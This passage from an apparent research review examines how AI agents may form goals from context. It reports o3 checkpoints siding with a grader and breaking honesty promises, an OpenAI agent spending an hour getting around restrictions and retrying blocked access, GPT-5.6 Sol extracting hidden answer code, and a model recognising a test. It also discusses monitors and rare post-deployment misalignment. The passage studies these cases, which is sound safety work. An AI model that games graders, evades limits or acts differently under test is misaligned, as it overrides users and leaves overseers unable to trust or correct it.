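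They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership or an invented European law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the models' choices changed comparatively little over the run. The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others.

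The clearest result came from a task in which the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete its work only by breaking that promise. The documents described either the grader as favoring completion and OpenAI's leadership as favoring honesty, or the reverse:

| | Early version of o3 | Late version of o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the promise when the grader favored completion | 40% | 87% |
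| Broke the promise when the grader favored honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Difference in log odds | 0.7 | 4.2 |

The late version already broke the promise at close to the higher rate before reading any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. Its responses to them showed that it would stop breaking the promise if it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though the leadership now favored completion. In a separate test, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on its tasks raised its average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

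The important question for a goal formed in context is whether the context can supply the belief. These figures don't directly show that, because fine-tuning put the belief in the weights. Some transcripts from the o3 run offer more direct evidence. In one, the user asked for an odd number, but other data in the prompt revealed a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model disregarded the request to satisfy the grader. In another, the model found a grading file that checked for an unrelated piece of code and added that code to its work. The researchers picked these transcripts as striking examples, but on evaluations meant to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 versions took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts.

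In the odd-number case, the context supplied an aim that contradicted the user's request, but the policy of pleasing the grader came from training, as did the sphere agent's policy of following its partner. This affects how a person could correct the model. Højmark and colleagues expect a reward-seeker to redirect its effort if it sees a cue that the tests no longer determine its reward. Telling such a model that only the program's real speed matters might therefore do little, while convincing it that nobody counts the score might correct it immediately.

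A deployed agent usually has no grader, but it may think it has one. Højmark and colleagues note that models sometimes misjudge whether a grader is present or what it rewards. If an agent decided that a score printed by a tool was its grade, it would acquire an aim from its context that nobody had assigned. This seems to be the best-supported route from current training methods to a goal formed in context, though every step still needs testing in ordinary use.

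Højmark and colleagues collected related findings by Anthropic from the training of newer models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs that the model was aware of a grader it never mentioned. In Claude Fable 5, pushing the activations away from a representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its training reward. These findings concern training, where a grader was scoring the output.

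*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempt to replicate the o3 result in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The effect didn't appear, so such training doesn't always produce reward-seeking, but the two models and their training differ in too many ways for the comparison to show why. The versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested also differ from the o3 that people used, because they had received no safety training.

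### What long-running agents have done

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is the most detailed public account of very long episodes. It describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

In one evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging tool, but the contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions and spent an hour getting around restrictions to do so.

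This has several features of a context-formed goal, since the aim came from a document the model read during the task, overrode what OpenAI had asked for, and persisted after an obstacle. But the document was a set of instructions, and submitting the result is part of entering the contest, so the model may just have given the wrong instruction priority. Reminding the model of the original request after the first failed submission would have helped distinguish these explanations, because a model that had only mistaken its priorities should then have posted to Slack and stopped.

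In another case, the model noticed that other systems had already submitted successful private solutions to the problem it was working on. It tried to obtain them, and when a security check blocked its first attempt, it tried a different method. The transfer test is designed to detect this kind of switch, so the model was clearly pursuing a goal. However, that goal was to solve the problem, as a person had asked it to do, and the model did not respect the limits on how to solve it.

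OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training them to remember kept the new model aligned for longer. This suggests that forgetting was part of the problem, since better memory would presumably have helped less if the model had replaced its instructions with a goal of its own. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole trajectory instead of judging each action separately. OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored limited access.

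An independent evaluation found similar persistence in a shorter setting. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it evaluated before release, had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR counts as cheating any attempt to do better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR adds that the prompts in its software can affect how often a model cheats. These tests gave the model a real, explicit target, so, as with the checklist, the cheating looks like an unwanted means to a given goal.

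In October 2026, OpenAI described further cases in which agents had read more permission into routine instructions than anyone meant to give. Such a case can't by itself show whether an agent has acquired a new goal or is being over-persistent, because both can lead to the same actions in a single run, and so to the same log. An over-persistent agent is still working on its assigned task and treats a limit as another obstacle, while an agent with a new goal is working on something that would still matter to it after the task was done. The agent's own explanation doesn't settle the question, since it may only be a plausible account of what the log contains.

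Investigators would have to rerun the episode with changes. They could complete the assigned task themselves partway through the run and see whether the agent stops, or offer it a permitted way to finish. An agent that was merely over-persistent should take that option. They could also remove the part of the context that seemed to prompt the behavior. They would need more than one run of each version, because chance affects what an agent does. When OpenAI replayed some of its incidents to test the new monitor, the model did not always repeat the original misbehavior.

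### Goals that could appear after release

Developers could also miss a goal that forms in context because it rarely appears. Redwood Research argues that an AI whose motives are genuinely benign in testing may adopt misaligned goals on a few unusual inputs after deployment. It might do so only when given an especially ambitious real-world task, for example. It might also consider drastic strategies only once it clearly has the computing power and contacts to carry them out, which are hard to provide in a test.

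Rarity alone would hide such a problem. If one episode in 100,000 triggered it, a developer testing 10,000 episodes would have about a 10% chance of seeing it. A million episodes of real use would produce about ten cases. The AI would not have to deceive anyone during testing, because it would not yet have the goal. Redwood Research concludes that this kind of failure may require less capability than the more familiar one, in which a model acquires a secret goal in training and hides it from every audit.

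Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* applies the same concern to reward-seekers and other models that pursue whatever gets their behavior selected. Their motives may start out selfish and unambitious, but the essay describes such motives as unstable and warns against assuming that an AI will keep the ones it had at the start of deployment. The warning gives developers a reason to keep testing models during use. It doesn't show that the dangerous inputs exist, and neither essay estimates how often they would occur. The experiments with reckless advice make the idea more plausible, though the models in them showed no sign of a lasting goal.

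A different argument, from 2025, concerns agents that reason about what they are doing. An agent on a long task divides it into subgoals, and after finishing one it has to recall what the subgoal was for. Suppose it has sorted product reviews into real and fake ones. It recalls that it did this to judge the product, because the user wanted to know whether to buy it. The agent would normally then deliver its answer. But the habit of recalling what each step is for could also lead it to ask why it does what users request.

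Its training never answered that question explicitly, so the agent would have to interpret its own dispositions. It might conclude that it should be helpful as its developers intended. It might instead decide that being harmless means preventing people from taking risks, or that "helpfulness" only ever meant following earlier text in its context. Such reasoning tends to involve imagined situations very unlike anything in training, such as having far more power. An agent that reached a firm conclusion might also try to protect it from later changes of mind, and the goal would then persist.

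One argument is that an agent could reflect on its goals during a task and adopt worse ones. A goal adopted this way would fit the definition of a context-formed goal unusually well, because its content would come from the agent's own reasoning during the episode. But a model with good dispositions will tend to reach good conclusions, and training on long tasks rewards sticking to the goal in the prompt. People have reported long conversations in which GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and to want to survive, but a model can play such a character without pursuing anything. The argument's author knew of no experiments that had tested it directly. One could have an agent reflect on its goals midway through a task in some runs and not in others, then compare its later actions, which would matter more than what it says about its goals.

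### Why the risk may still be low

An agent's state is short-lived, which limits the damage a temporary objective can do. That limit is weaker when an agent works for days in one episode, and Redwood Research expects developers to let agents keep more of their state as they give them more independence.

Weak planning is another reason, because an agent that pursues an unwanted goal clumsily will probably fail or attract attention. Redwood Research considers lasting misalignment that arises during use quite unlikely in the models it discusses, because they are unreliable and poor at acting unnoticed and planning long-term. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they attributed this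 mainly to the limited capabilities of Anthropic's models, not to safeguards or alignment training. Their review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

That reason is therefore temporary. The newer model kept trying for an hour where its predecessors gave up, which suggests that such limits can recede quickly. Redwood Research warns against using a lack of past failures as the main evidence of safety, because poor planning may have prevented those failures and better planning would remove that obstacle.

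Newer models mostly resisted goal drift in the experiments, and some ignored reckless advice. This robustness will not necessarily disappear as models become more capable. But the tests were much shorter than the longest episodes of deployed agents. GPT-5.5 also identified at least one of Højmark and colleagues' prompts as a test and behaved accordingly, so its resistance to reckless advice may partly reflect what it thought the experimenters were looking for.
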